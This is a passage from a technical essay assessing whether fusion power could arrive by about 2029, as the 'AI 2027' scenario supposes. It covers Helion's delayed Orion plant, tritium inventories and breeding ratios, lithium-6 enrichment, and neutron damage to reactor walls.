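| Summer 2025 | – | Electricity for Microsoft in 2028 |
| February 2026 | – | First electricity to the grid in 2028 |
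| Summer 2026 | Electricity from fusion, no longer "net" | "Initial operations" in 2028; full power in 2029 or 2030 |

Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference in Boston that Orion would "in no universe" reach 50 megawatts in 2028. The ramp-up schedule had always put full power in 2029, but that may now slip to 2030, and Helion has removed from its website the prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. Siebens said the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. Neither company has explained whether the plant must also supply electricity by then. Helion might therefore be able to meet the deadline with a plant that runs but uses more electricity than it makes.

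Helion is building Orion before Polaris has finished its tests. It began work at the site in Malaga, Washington, in July 2025, after an environmental review, and started on the generator building in 2026, according to Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant*. In February, Helion was not yet assembling the fusion machine because engineers were still refining the design, Blum (2026) reported in *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*. Starting early saves time if the design works, but Helion may have to rebuild parts of the plant if Polaris shows that Orion needs a larger plasma or a stronger magnetic field.

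A lack of money does not seem to be holding Helion back. By September it had 800 employees and had raised more than $1.5 billion (Stiffler, 2026, *With a headcount topping 800, Helion opens Seattle office*). A week later it added $35 million to its latest funding round, bringing the round to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). Investors in that round valued the company at $15.5 billion.

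Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is one of Helion's main backers and became its chairman in 2015. He left the board in 2026 as the two companies explored a partnership. His departure reduces a conflict of interest, since he would otherwise have helped lead both companies in any deal. OpenAI's interest, like Microsoft's contract, is evidence that AI companies want the electricity, but it is weak evidence that Polaris works.

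Nearly every other fusion developer is aiming for the 2030s at the earliest, according to Neuhauser. Carter, who led a 2021 Department of Energy report that set a target of 2040, thinks a pilot plant is feasible in the 2030s. Helion's schedule is therefore unusually early even among companies with a commercial interest in optimism, and its record on Polaris is a reason to expect a later date. Helion took about three years to go from announcing Polaris to switching it on, and the machine has not produced net electricity in almost two years of operation. Even if Orion reaches full power in 2029, its 50 megawatts would be an eighth of ARC's planned output and about 0.1% of the 38 gigawatts that *AI 2027* estimates for AI worldwide in 2026.

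## Tritium supply and breeding

Helion hopes to move away from tritium, but ITER, SPARC and ARC depend on it. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal, counts 30 fusion projects that plan to burn deuterium and tritium. Builders can buy deuterium, but the world's civilian tritium would run a large plant for only about six months. A plant therefore needs an outside supply to start and must then breed its own. The existing stock could start several plants, and after that the number of new plants depends on how much spare tritium the running ones can breed.

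### How much a plant burns, and how much exists

A plant with 1 gigawatt of fusion power needs 3.55 × 10²⁰ reactions a second, and each reaction uses up one tritium nucleus weighing 5.0 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms. Over the 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, this comes to

3.55 × 10²⁰ × 5.0 × 10⁻²⁷ × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 56 kg,

or about 154 grams a day. Published figures range from 50 to 160 kilograms, mostly because some refer to a gigawatt of fusion power and others to a gigawatt of electricity. A plant that turned 35% of its fusion energy into electricity would burn 160 kilograms for each gigawatt-year it generated, which is the figure in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*.

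Nearly all civilian tritium comes from heavy-water fission reactors, mainly the Canadian CANDU type. The hydrogen in heavy water is deuterium, which occasionally absorbs a neutron and becomes tritium. *Global supply of tritium for fusion R&D from heavy water reactors* (Coleman and Kovari, 2018) estimated that these reactors make 228 grams of tritium per gigawatt-year of electricity. At that rate, fueling one gigawatt of fusion would take about 245 gigawatts of heavy-water reactors.

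Only Canada and South Korea were extracting this tritium from the water in 2018, and Romania plans to start in 2028. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) puts the yearly output for commercial use at about 2 kilograms. RSIS (2025), a Singapore policy school, expects output to decline.

Estimates of the civilian tritium stock range from 20 kilograms, a figure NEI Magazine takes from ITER, to about 30 kilograms, according to Canadian Nuclear Laboratories (2025). Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a stock of 30 kilograms loses 1.6 kilograms in a year, nearly as much as the 2 kilograms the reactors add. If output stayed at that level, the stock could never exceed about 36 kilograms.

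ITER is likely to be the largest single buyer of tritium. Coleman and Kovari give an unofficial estimate of 12.3 kilograms over its lifetime. They calculated that between 0 and 27.7 kilograms would be left for other plants in 2055, depending mostly on how many heavy-water reactors Canada, South Korea and Romania refurbish. They assumed that ITER would begin using tritium in 2036, but it now plans to begin in 2039. More than half of the tritium in storage today will have decayed by then, so saving it for ITER is wasteful. Some of the tritium used by a plant that started in 2029 would otherwise have decayed before ITER could use it.

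Tritium costs $30,000 to $40,000 per gram, according to Stephen Wheeler of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA). Even at the lower price, 56 kilograms would cost $1.7 billion, about five times what the plant's electricity would bring in at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Around the fuel loop

Most of the tritium in a plant is on its way to or from the plasma. If 2% of the tritium burns each time it passes through a 1-gigawatt plant, operators have to inject 7.7 kilograms a day to burn 154 grams. They shoot most of it into the plasma as frozen pellets. Many of the pellets' atoms never get deep enough to fuse, and others escape before they react. Vacuum pumps remove the unburned 7.5 kilograms along with the helium the reactions produce.

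The exhaust goes to a tritium plant, where one system removes impurities and another separates the hydrogen isotopes. The tritium then returns to storage and from there to the injectors. On average, an atom makes this trip 50 times before it burns, so a loss of one atom in a thousand per trip would lose tritium equal to 5% of the amount burned.

The blanket has to replace the 154 grams of tritium that burned. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lithium splits into tritium and helium and releases another 4.8 MeV. Lithium-7 can also make tritium, but only when a fast neutron hits it, and it does not absorb that neutron. The tritium breeding ratio (TBR) is the number of tritium atoms made for each one burned. Each D-T reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so a blanket that caught every neutron in lithium-6 would have a TBR of exactly 1. Real blankets lose some neutrons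 to steel and to the openings for heating and exhaust. Designers make up for this with beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when a fast one hits them.

The margin for tritium breeding is small. Ward, Pearson and colleagues (2026) report in *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* that each centimeter of steel in the inner wall lowers the tritium breeding ratio (TBR) by 7 to 10%. In ARC's design, the vacuum vessel sits inside a tank of FLiBe, a molten salt of lithium, beryllium and fluorine, so that breeding material surrounds as much of the plasma as possible.

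The plant must still extract the new tritium from the blanket. In ARC, the salt would flow through an extraction system and then a heat exchanger before returning to the tank. Some tritium would stay in the salt, leak through hot metal or lodge in the walls. Meschini, Ferry and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and analysis of the tritium fuel cycle*, found that poor extraction hardly affects whether ARC can fuel itself. When they lowered the extraction efficiency from 95% to 40%, the required TBR rose only from 1.15 to 1.16, because the salt carries missed tritium back through the system. The main drawback is that more tritium builds up in the blanket, which makes maintenance and licensing harder.

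### Why the start-up inventory varies so much

When a plant starts, its tritium storage tanks empty faster than they refill, because tritium is filling the pumps and separation columns and the newly bred tritium has not yet come out of the blanket. In a simplified version of the ARC model, the stored amount stops falling after 2.7 days. The start-up inventory has to cover this period and leave a reserve in case something breaks.

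The amount held up in exhaust processing is the daily flow multiplied by the processing time in days. For 1 gigawatt of fusion power:

| Share of injected tritium that burns | Injected per day | In processing, if it takes 1 hour | 4 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 43 kg | 1.8 kg | 7.1 kg | 42 kg |
| 2% | 7.7 kg | 0.3 kg | 1.3 kg | 7.5 kg |
| 5% | 3.1 kg | 0.1 kg | 0.5 kg | 2.9 kg |
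| 10% | 1.5 kg | 0.06 kg | 0.2 kg | 1.4 kg |

In *Physics and technology considerations for the deuterium–tritium fuel cycle* (2021), Abdou and colleagues calculated that if ITER injected an even mixture of deuterium and tritium, only about 0.36% of the tritium would burn. To be reasonably confident that a plant can fuel itself, they think more than 2% must burn and processing must take one to four hours, compared with 24 hours in an earlier test system. A 3-gigawatt plant would need about 11 kilograms of tritium to start if 2% burned and processing took four hours, but less than 5 kilograms if 5% burned and processing took one hour.

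Meschini and colleagues adapted this model to a 525-megawatt version of ARC. With a 2% burn fraction and a four-hour processing time, the plant needs 1.14 kilograms of tritium. Faster processing, more recycling and more reliable operation together reduce this only to 1.12 kilograms, probably because much of the inventory is a reserve that would keep the plant running for a day with a quarter of the system broken. Raising the burn fraction to 10% reduces the requirement to 0.33 kilograms, because less tritium flows through the plant and the reserve can be smaller too.

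Some later designs assume even less tritium. *MANTA* (2024), a design study for a pilot plant, gives 440 grams. *Yinsen* (2026), a design for ships and remote sites, gives about 0.43 grams per megawatt, a fifth of the ARC figure for the same power. By contrast, Wheeler told Science Business in 2024 that commissioning and starting a plant might take up to 10 kilograms.

A stock of 30 kilograms could therefore start three plants that needed 10 kilograms each, or fifteen that needed 2. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a single plant starts in 2029. A shortage of tritium is unlikely to prevent that, but it could easily prevent a hundredth plant from starting.

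Even a small start-up inventory of tritium would be large compared with what laboratories store today. According to *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, tritium laboratories in Japan and Germany store 60 and 40 grams respectively, and JET stored 90 grams. A special economic zone could waive limits on tritium storage, but a leak there would be just as dangerous.

### How long one plant takes to supply another

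Let *I* be a plant's tritium stock in kilograms and *t* the time in years. For 1 gigawatt of fusion power running all year,

d*I*/d*t* = (TBR − 1) × 56 − 0.056 × *I*.

The first term is the tritium the plant breeds beyond what it burns, and the second is decay. The decay constant is ln(2)/12.3, or 0.056 per year. Breeding adds the same amount every year, but decay removes more as the stock grows, so the stock levels off at 1,000 × (TBR − 1) kilograms. That is 20 kilograms at a TBR of 1.02 and 50 kilograms at 1.05.

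A plant that started with *I*₀ can supply an identical one when its stock reaches 2*I*₀. If *S* is the level at which the stock stops growing, this takes

*t* = (1/0.056) × ln[(*S* − *I*₀)/(*S* − 2*I*₀)].

For example, at a TBR of 1.02 a plant breeds a surplus of 1.12 kilograms a year. If it starts with 2 kilograms, about 0.11 kilograms decay in the first year, so the stock grows by roughly 1 kilogram a year and doubles in a little over two years. The values of TBR and start-up inventory below are illustrative:

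| TBR | Start-up inventory | Time to supply a second plant, running all year | Running 70% of the time | Doubling time of a large fleet that pools its surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 2 kg | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.02 | 10 kg | Never | Never | 12 years |
| 1.05 | 2 kg | 9 months | 13 months | 6 months |
| 1.05 | 10 kg | 5.1 years | 9.1 years | 3.1 years |

In the second row, the stock approaches 20 kilograms but never reaches it, because decay eventually cancels the whole surplus. The last column assumes that all plants run all year and that each new one starts breeding as soon as the fleet has saved enough tritium for it. A large fleet doubles faster than a single plant because its plants can pool their tritium instead of waiting for one plant to save a full start-up load.

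The robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles in about a year. Of the single plants in the table, only the one with a TBR of 1.05 and a 2-kilogram inventory can match that, and it would have to run at least 77% of the time. Doubling in one year of continuous running requires a TBR of 1.04 with a 2-kilogram inventory and 1.19 with a 10-kilogram inventory. Meschini and colleagues expect the best blankets for a large demonstration plant to reach a TBR between 1.1 and 1.2, so a plant that needed 10 kilograms would have to be near the top of that range.

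Their ARC model is stricter than the stock equation. It includes small losses in each component and requires twice the start-up inventory to be in storage, in addition to the tritium in the pipes. With a 2% burn and 70% availability, ARC would need a TBR of 1.113 to double its inventory in one year and 1.067 to double it in two. Two separate calculations for ARC-like machines give achievable TBRs of 1.053 and 1.07. At those values, ARC would take about two years at best to double its tritium. Making the vessel from a vanadium alloy instead of a nickel alloy might raise the TBR to as much as 1.2, though the vanadium alloy would also have to withstand the neutrons.

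Other designs are predicted to build up spare tritium faster. *MANTA* predicts enough to start another plant every six months, and *Yinsen* predicts a doubling time of 69 days, both with a TBR of 1.10. The arithmetic is sound, but the times are short mainly because the predicted start-up inventories are small, and nobody has run a fuel loop that could confirm these predictions.

Reliability matters too, because tritium decays even when the plant is not running. Abdou and colleagues found that a plant running less than 10% of the time could not fuel itself under any conditions they tried, and they are reasonably confident that it could only if it ran more than 50% of the time. This is a particular problem for the first plants, which are likely to break down often.

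Designers can raise the TBR and shrink the start-up inventory, so superintelligence could probably shorten these doubling times. It couldn't slow the decay of tritium or get more than one neutron from each D-T reaction.

### What blanket experiments have measured

Nobody has run a full breeding blanket on a fusion machine. SPARC will not have one, and ITER's test modules will produce a negligible amount of tritium. The evidence so far comes from much smaller experiments. *BABY 1L* (Delaporte-Mathurin, Goles and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, at MIT. The researchers melted a liter of lithium salt in a metal crucible and placed a small D-T neutron generator underneath. Gas flowing over the salt and around the crucible carried the tritium into vials of water, where they counted its radioactive decays. Metal foils near the generator recorded how many neutrons it had produced.

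In four runs, a generator beside one liter of salt produced 40 trillion neutrons, which made 98 billion tritium atoms, about half a trillionth of a gram. The tritium breeding ratio (TBR), the number of tritium atoms made per neutron, was 0.00246. This low ratio is not evidence against breeding in a power plant, because the salt caught few of the neutrons, whereas a plant's blanket would surround the plasma. An earlier test with a tenth as much salt had a TBR about one-sixth as high.

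The simulation had predicted a TBR of 0.00208, and the measured average was 18% higher. In one run the TBR was almost twice the prediction, probably because hydrogen in the gas washed out tritium left over from an earlier run. The researchers call the overall agreement very good, and it is for an experiment this small. But a difference of only 3% can matter for a power plant. In the table above, a plant with a TBR of 1.02 can never supply a second plant, while one with a TBR of 1.05 can do so in five years. Errors in the nuclear data alone could change a calculated TBR by 1 to 5%, according to Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues. Better simulation cannot remove those errors, so someone will have to measure the TBR of a blanket that surrounds a strong neutron source.

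The runs also showed that tritium leaves molten salt slowly. With pure helium as the sweep gas, collecting it took 30 to 60 days, and bubbling the helium through the salt made little difference. When the gas contained 0.1% hydrogen from the start, the run took about four days, probably because the hydrogen replaced tritium stuck to metal surfaces. AI might find cheap improvements like this quickly, but the researchers still need more runs to learn how the effect depends on the amount of hydrogen.

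The MIT salt contained lithium chloride and lithium fluoride, while ARC would use FLiBe. According to Meschini and colleagues, measurements of how readily tritium dissolves in and moves through FLiBe differ by orders of magnitude. *Tritium speciation and transport in molten FLiBe* (2026) still describes tritium's behavior in the salt as uncertain. The MIT program plans a larger experiment with FLiBe.

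UKAEA's blanket-testing program and UNITY-2, a fuel-cycle test facility in Ontario, should also help. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins UKAEA's tritium blanket testing programme* (2026) reported in July that Commonwealth Fusion Systems had become the first company from outside Britain to join the UKAEA program. CNL and the Japanese company Kyoto Fusioneering are building UNITY-2, which will circulate deuterium, tritium and helium through a complete fuel-processing loop. Commissioning was due to begin in 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Construction begins on UNITY-2 fusion fuel cycle test facility* (2025). UNITY-2 can test whether processing in a few hours is realistic, but not how much tritium would burn, because it has no fusion plasma.

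### Lithium-6 and beryllium

Lithium is plentiful. A 1-gigawatt plant would use only about 100 kilograms a year, while battery makers and other users may need more than a million tonnes a year by 2040. But lithium-6 is scarce, making up 7.5% of natural lithium, and many blanket designs need lithium enriched to 60 to 90% lithium-6.

The plant also has to hold far more lithium-6 than it consumes. Ward and colleagues estimate that a blanket contains about 50 tonnes. Because solid blankets wear out, they add a spare, for a total of 100 tonnes per gigawatt of heat. ARC might need less, because neutrons do not damage its liquid salt, so it would not need a spare. Even 50 tonnes is far more than anyone can supply today. Lithium-6 sells for about $50,000 per kilogram in small quantities, so 100 tonnes would cost $5 billion at that price. At $5,000 per kilogram, the same amount would still add $500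 million to a plant that Ward and colleagues expect to cost about $2 billion.

The only process that has enriched lithium on an industrial scale relies on lithium-6 binding to mercury slightly more readily than lithium-7 does. Between 1953 and 1963, the US nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge used 11,000 tonnes of mercury to produce about 100 tonnes of lithium-6, which Ward and colleagues estimate is enough for one gigawatt-scale fusion plant. About a tenth of the mercury escaped. The world now produces roughly 2,000 tonnes of mercury a year, mostly in China, and an international convention restricts its production and trade. Governments also control exports of enriched lithium because it is used in thermonuclear weapons.

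For a first fusion plant, the bottleneck is mainly building a lithium enrichment plant and running it for years. For hundreds of fusion plants, the mercury used in enrichment would run short. Chemists and engineers are working on methods that use lasers, ring-shaped molecules called crown ethers, or algae, but none has publicly worked at scale. Better chemistry could help a great deal, and AI might find it, but the new process would still need factories.

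A blanket of natural lithium would avoid enrichment, but in one European design, enriching the lithium to 60% raised the TBR by about a quarter. Without enrichment, a blanket's TBR of 1.15 would drop to about 0.92, too low to fuel its plant. Ward and colleagues think designers may be able to recover enough neutrons in other ways, such as by using thinner walls.

Beryllium multiplies neutrons and so reduces the need for lithium enrichment, but world mines produce only a few hundred tonnes a year, largely for aerospace parts, electronics and copper alloys. FLiBe is 9% beryllium by weight, so a plant with a 300-cubic-meter tank of it would need about 54 tonnes of beryllium. That is a noticeable share of a year's output, and a thousand such plants would need more than a century of mining at the present rate. Lead is cheap and also multiplies neutrons, but some designs that mix it with lithium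 require 90% lithium-6, which is also scarce.

### Can a plant start without tritium?

A plant could in principle start on deuterium alone. Half of the reactions make tritium directly, and a blanket can breed more from the neutrons that the other half release, so each reaction provides roughly one tritium atom.

At the temperature and density of a D-T plant, deuterium nuclei react with each other only about one forty-fifth as often as the D-T mixture does. A machine designed for 1 gigawatt but fueled only with deuterium would therefore make a little over 1 kilogram of tritium a year. Collecting 2 kilograms would take more than a year and a half. Collecting 10 would take almost eleven years because some of the tritium would decay, though operators could speed up the later stages by burning some of it as it accumulated. Coleman and Kovari cite a similar estimate of 3 to 5 kilograms in about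 five years.

During that time the plant would draw electricity to heat its plasma and sell none. *Too cheap to meter* (2026), a study of fusion costs, calls tritium-free start-up possible in theory but impractical. The objection is mainly financial, and interest payments might not matter in a robot economy. The delay would still be a physical bottleneck, because a reaction rate determines its length. An economy that doubled every year would probably do better to build something else while it waited for tritium from its existing plants.

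### Burning more of the fuel

The most promising way to make the tritium stock last longer is to burn a larger share of it on each pass through the plasma. Abdou and colleagues calculate that this share could rise from 0.36% to between 1.8% and 3.6% if ITER put tritium only into the pellets that fuel the core and used deuterium alone at the edge.

Meschini and colleagues think that earlier models were too pessimistic because they assumed that unburned tritium goes straight out with the exhaust. Many atoms return to the plasma several times before a pump catches them. Each burned tritium atom leaves one helium atom, so the composition of the exhaust shows how much has burned. If the pumps remove *x* helium atoms for every atom of hydrogen fuel, and the fuel is half tritium, the share that burns is

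2*x*/(1 + 2*x*).

If a power plant's core has 5.5 helium atoms for every 100 fuel atoms, and the ratio in the exhaust is a tenth as high, about 1% of the tritium burns. In existing tokamaks, the exhaust ratio has been 50 to 100% of the core ratio. In that range, the plant would burn 5 to 10% of its tritium, enough to reduce the start-up inventory severalfold.

Operators could raise the share by leaving more helium in the plasma, but helium displaces fuel. With 5 helium nuclei for every 100 electrons, fusion power falls by 19%, and with 10 it falls by 36%. Designers can therefore trade fusion power for tritium savings, or the reverse.

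Recycling exhaust straight back to the injectors involves a similar compromise. It avoids the slow separation step, but the deuterium that operators add at the edge gradually dilutes the tritium. *On the Relationship Between Plasma and Tritium Fuel Cycle Through Matter Injection* (2026) finds that in some cases a plant can recover most of the lost power only by doubling its start-up inventory. *Tritium-Lean Fusion Power Plants with Asymmetric Deuterium-Tritium Transport and Pumping* (2024) explores plasmas that contain less tritium to begin with. *Simultaneous Enhancement of Tritium Burn Efficiency and Fusion Power* (2024) proposes adding fuel whose nuclei spin in the same direction, which makes them fuse more readily. This would help only if the nuclei stayed aligned in the hot plasma.

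These are design problems, and a superintelligence could search the possible compromises far faster than people can. But the models used to evaluate them extrapolate from plasmas that barely heat themselves. SPARC could provide the first useful measurements of helium in a high-Q plasma. Until some machine does, nobody can be sure whether a plant would burn 1% or 10% of its tritium.

### Other fuels and more fission

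Changing the fuel would avoid the shortage but make fusion harder. Helion's helium-3 cycle doesn't need a tritium supply and produces tritium as a by-product. A plant that ran permanently on deuterium would not need a stock either, but it would have to hold its heat much better than a D-T plant. The deuterium plant would still produce fast neutrons, because much of the tritium it made would burn immediately.

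Fission reactors could also make more tritium. The United States already makes it for nuclear weapons by placing special absorber rods in two ordinary power reactors at Watts Bar, Tennessee. According to NEI Magazine, the two reactors are expected to produce up to 4 kilograms over the coming 18-month fuel cycles. In a 2024 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Taylor Loy proposed using spare capacity of this kind and tritium from dismantled warheads to start the first fusion plants. Heavy-water reactors could also make more tritium if their operators added lithium-6.

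Most of the obstacles to this are regulatory and economic. Operators would have to modify and relicense their reactors and would lose some electricity, and according to an old US government estimate, tritium from absorber rods costs about twice as much as tritium from heavy water. A government in a hurry could accept these drawbacks. The rods would still have to spend about 18 months in the reactor, nearly as long as the longest interval between superintelligence and fusion power in the slowdown ending. If all 4 kilograms went to fusion, they would start two plants that needed 2 kilograms each.

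## Materials that must survive the neutrons

A plant with enough tritium still has to withstand the neutrons, which damage the inner wall as they pass through it to the blanket. No existing machine can expose steel to fusion neutrons for long enough to show how a power plant's wall would age, and the first one that could is still under construction in Spain.

### What a fast neutron does to steel

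A D-T neutron starts with 14.1 MeV and travels about ten centimeters between collisions. If it only bounces off iron nuclei, it loses around 4% of its energy each time and slows to 10 keV after about 200 collisions. The iron atoms it hits recoil and knock others out of place. According to *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, displacing an atom in a typical wall material takes 40 to 80 electronvolts, so one neutron carries enough energy to displace more than 100,000 atoms.

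Engineers measure this damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the calculated number of times the average atom has left its place. Steel at 15 dpa is still solid because nearly all the atoms settle back into the crystal almost at once. The rest leave gaps and clusters that make the metal harder and more brittle. The gaps can also merge into voids, which make the metal swell.

A fast neutron can also break a helium nucleus off an iron nucleus. Helium does not dissolve in steel, so it collects in bubbles, which help voids grow and weaken the boundaries between the metal's crystal grains. *Neutron-induced dpa, transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials* (2013) calculates that iron facing the plasma would gain up to 140 helium atoms per million in a year at full power. At that rate, the wall would take just under three years to reach around 400 per million, the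 level at which steels are known to fracture differently. Production falls below 10 per million a year within the blanket itself, so the problem is mostly in the layers nearest the plasma.

Estimates of the yearly dose vary. For DEMO, Europe's planned demonstration plant, *Developing Structural, High-heat flux and Plasma Facing Materials* (2014) gives a calculated dose of 12 dpa per year at full power and uses 15 to be cautious. *Understanding the mechanical properties of reduced activation steels* (2018) gives 25 to 30, which looks too high for the conditions it describes. It assumes that neutrons deliver less than two megawatts per square meter. As a rule of thumb, steel takes about 10 dpa per year for each megawatt per square meter, which would put the dose below about 20.

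Neutrons damage materials faster in a compact plant. One version of ARC would produce 1,130 megawatts of fusion power inside a wall of 285 square meters. Neutrons would carry about 3.2 megawatts through each square meter, enough to cause 32 dpa a year in steel.

### Why fission reactors are an imperfect test

The leading candidates for the wall are reduced-activation steels, which contain elements such as chromium, tungsten and vanadium in place of others that would stay radioactive for much longer. Researchers have irradiated some of them to 70–80 dpa in fission reactors, about the dose DEMO's wall would receive in five years at full power.

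Most fission neutrons are too slow to make helium in iron. Steel in a fission reactor typically gains less than one helium atom per million atoms for each displacement per atom (dpa), compared with about 12 in a fusion plant. At 80 dpa, a fusion wall would contain nearly 1,000 helium atoms per million, and a fission specimen fewer than 80. *Scoping of material response under DEMO neutron irradiation* (2016) concludes that a fission dose high enough to produce the right amount of gas would cause far too many displacements.

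Researchers can add boron or nickel to steel so that it produces more helium in a fission reactor, but this changes the material they want to test. *Intermediate energy proton irradiation* (2020) instead proposes proton beams as a rapid test for fusion and fission materials. If a beam delivered 0.3 dpa a day, a specimen would reach 30 dpa in 100 days. This is probably the best option when time is short, and it could rule out bad alloys. But such protons penetrate only a millimeter or so of steel, so they cannot test a thick weld. Fast damage also differs from slow damage, because the defects have less time to move and recombine.

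### IFMIF-DONES and the time a test takes

IFMIF-DONES, near Granada, should provide a closer match. Its accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei into a stream of liquid lithium, producing neutrons with energies similar to those in a fusion plant. It is designed to deliver 20 to 30 dpa within two and a half years in a volume of 0.3 liters, and 50 dpa within three years in 0.1 liters. Because these volumes are so small, researchers will have to use miniature specimens and choose carefully which alloys, welds and temperatures to test.

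Work on the main IFMIF-DONES building began in August 2026, according to Nova Ciencia's *El Comité de Gobierno del IFMIF-Dones se reúne en Escúzar* (2026). Granada es Noticia's *Arrancan en Escúzar las obras del edificio* reported that in late September crews were still preparing the ground and expected to start on the structure in about two months. The facility could be operating by 2034, according to *DONES Programme collaboration takes shape*, an update from Fusion for Energy, the EU's fusion agency. The agency's *European Union to invest 202 million EUR to IFMIF-DONES* (2025) says the EU is contributing €202 million, about a quarter of the cost, which implies a total of roughly €800 million. An industry study estimates that the facility will still need €2.6 billion to €3.3 billion of investment over its whole life.

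The exposure time is a wall's lifetime dose divided by the yearly dose in the test facility. The table uses 15 dpa a year for the plant and two rates for IFMIF-DONES, 10 dpa a year in the larger volume and 17 in the smaller. The last column assumes that exposure starts in January 2034 and that cooling and examining the specimens takes another year.

| Wall life at full power | Dose | Exposure at 10 dpa a year | Exposure at 17 dpa a year | Results |
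|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 dpa | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | Late 2035 to mid-2036 |
| 2 years | 30 dpa | 3 years | 1.8 years | Late 2036 to early 2038 |
| 5 years | 75 dpa | 7.5 years | 4.5 years | Mid-2039 to mid-2042 |

Robots could build such a facility much faster, since the wait until 2034 is mainly a fabrication bottleneck, but the exposure time is a physical limit. If they finished a copy in April 2029, a year after superintelligence arrives in the slowdown ending, a specimen would not reach 30 dpa until early 2031. Ten copies could test ten times as many specimens, but each would still take as long to reach that dose. A more intense neutron source would shorten the wait, but it would share the proton beam's problem that damage done quickly differs from damage done slowly.

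Other neutron sources are much weaker or less certain. *NESSA* (Dawn, Arnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a D-T generator at Uppsala University that produces 470 million neutrons a second. Even if all of them passed through one square centimeter of steel, the steel would take nearly 10,000 years to reach 1 dpa. The generator is better suited to measuring nuclear data and testing electronics.

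Experimental tokamaks run too briefly to help much in testing materials for neutron damage. *Compact Experimental Negative TriAngUlarity Reactor (CENTAUR)* (2026), a design study for a machine similar to SPARC, plans for 3,000 ten-second pulses. At SPARC's power, those pulses would total about eight hours of operation and cause about 0.02 displacements per atom (dpa). ITER might reach about 3 dpa over its lifetime.

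The EU may build better test facilities. Its strategy of December 2, 2026 proposes a magnetic fusion pilot plant and a laser fusion facility to test technology for the first power plants. The Commission wants both running by the early 2030s but has yet to select sites, and interested member states would have to pay for them, according to World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026).

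### Heat on the divertor

The wall also has to withstand heat, especially at the divertor, the plate that receives the plasma's exhaust. Designers usually try to keep the steady load there below about 10 megawatts per square meter, or 10,000 times full sunlight. In the ARC version above, helium nuclei would heat the plasma with 226 megawatts, all of which has to leave the plasma. If 200 megawatts landed on two square meters of divertor, the load would be ten times the limit. ARC would therefore have to radiate most of the heat away before it reached the divertor, as SPARC's operators plan to do.

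*Yinsen*, the design for ships and remote sites, reports simulations in which a modest amount of neon keeps the peak load well below 10 megawatts per square meter. That is encouraging, but *Yinsen* has about a ninth as much helium heating as ARC. Neutrons add to the problem by reducing how well the plate conducts heat. A thicker plate would have more material to lose to erosion, but its surface would run hotter.

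Recent long pulses show that some of this works. In January 2025 China's EAST tokamak held a plasma for 1,066 seconds, and in February France's WEST held one for 1,337 seconds with about 2 megawatts of heating. That was long enough for WEST's water-cooled tungsten parts to reach a steady temperature, and its operators kept the plasma under control throughout. But WEST's total heat was only about 2.7 gigajoules, which a plant exhausting 200 megawatts would produce in 13 seconds. Neither pulse used tritium, so they provide almost no evidence about neutron damage.

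Heat exhaust should still be the quicker of the two problems to solve. A plate that overheats does so within seconds or minutes, so engineers with a powerful enough tokamak could try many designs in a year. Erosion would take longer to measure.

### Building a first plant anyway

None of this has to delay a first plant, because its wall does not have to last for decades. The builders could use a known steel, replace the wall well before it reached a worrying dose, and improve it later. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, whose authors work for a fusion investment adviser, finds that replacing a wall quickly and cheaply matters more than making it last as long as possible.

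The paper's formula shows what this would cost in downtime. Its standard wall can pass 3.125 megawatt-years of fusion energy per square meter, which is about 25 dpa in steel. At ARC's 4 megawatts per square meter, that wall would last a little over nine months. The share of time the plant could run depends on how long each replacement takes:

| Time to replace the wall | Share of time running |
|---|---|
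| 5 weeks | 89% |
| 3 months | 76% |
| 1 year | 44% |
| 2 years | 28% |

If replacing the wall takes three months, a wall that lasts to 75 dpa would raise the share of time the plant runs from 76% to 90%. Without a better steel, the plant would therefore run about a seventh less, which would not stop anyone from building it. Slow replacement would do more harm. Changing ITER's blanket modules by remote handling would take two years, and a plant shut for that long after every nine months of operation would probably not breed enough tritium for its own use.

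Replacing the wall in three months would be difficult. The crew would have to drain the blanket, open the machine, remove highly radioactive parts, install new ones and restart everything, and might also have to warm and recool the magnets. *Yinsen* compares the job to "open-heart surgery" and says there is unlikely to be a machine to practice on. A robot economy could build a full-size dummy for practice, so plentiful robots would help more here than in most places. To meet the target in *Criteria*, each new wall, if made of solid steel, could cost no more than about $38,000 a tonne, finished and installed. Cars cost about $25,000 a tonne and nuclear submarines about $350,000.

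*Yinsen* avoids replacements by running at low power. It spreads 130 megawatts of fusion power over enough wall that only 0.7 megawatts pass through each square meter. At the planned 40% utilization, the most exposed part of its vanadium-alloy vessel would take less than 2 dpa a year and reach the 35 dpa limit after about 20 years. A plant like this could run through 2029 without exceeding doses that researchers already understand reasonably well. But such a large and complex machine would supply only about 25 megawatts of electricity, and *Criteria* calculates that a plant normally needs at least 2 megawatts per square meter to pay for itself. A low-power plant could therefore satisfy the looser reading of *AI 2027*, in which fusion power has arrived, but it would be a poor model for building thousands more.

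Liquid walls avoid much of the damage because a liquid has no crystal structure to disrupt. In HYLIFE-2, a design that compresses its fuel with ion beams, molten salt flows between the fuel and the steel, which allows 11 megawatts per square meter. General Fusion's design uses about two meters of liquid lead and lithium. But a liquid wall does not protect every solid part from wear. General Fusion's pistons would have to withstand enormous stress about once a second, and in a laser plant with a liquid wall, the final optics may still face the neutrons. In a tokamak, vapor from the liquid could also cool the plasma. ARC keeps its salt behind a solid vessel, which the neutrons still damage.

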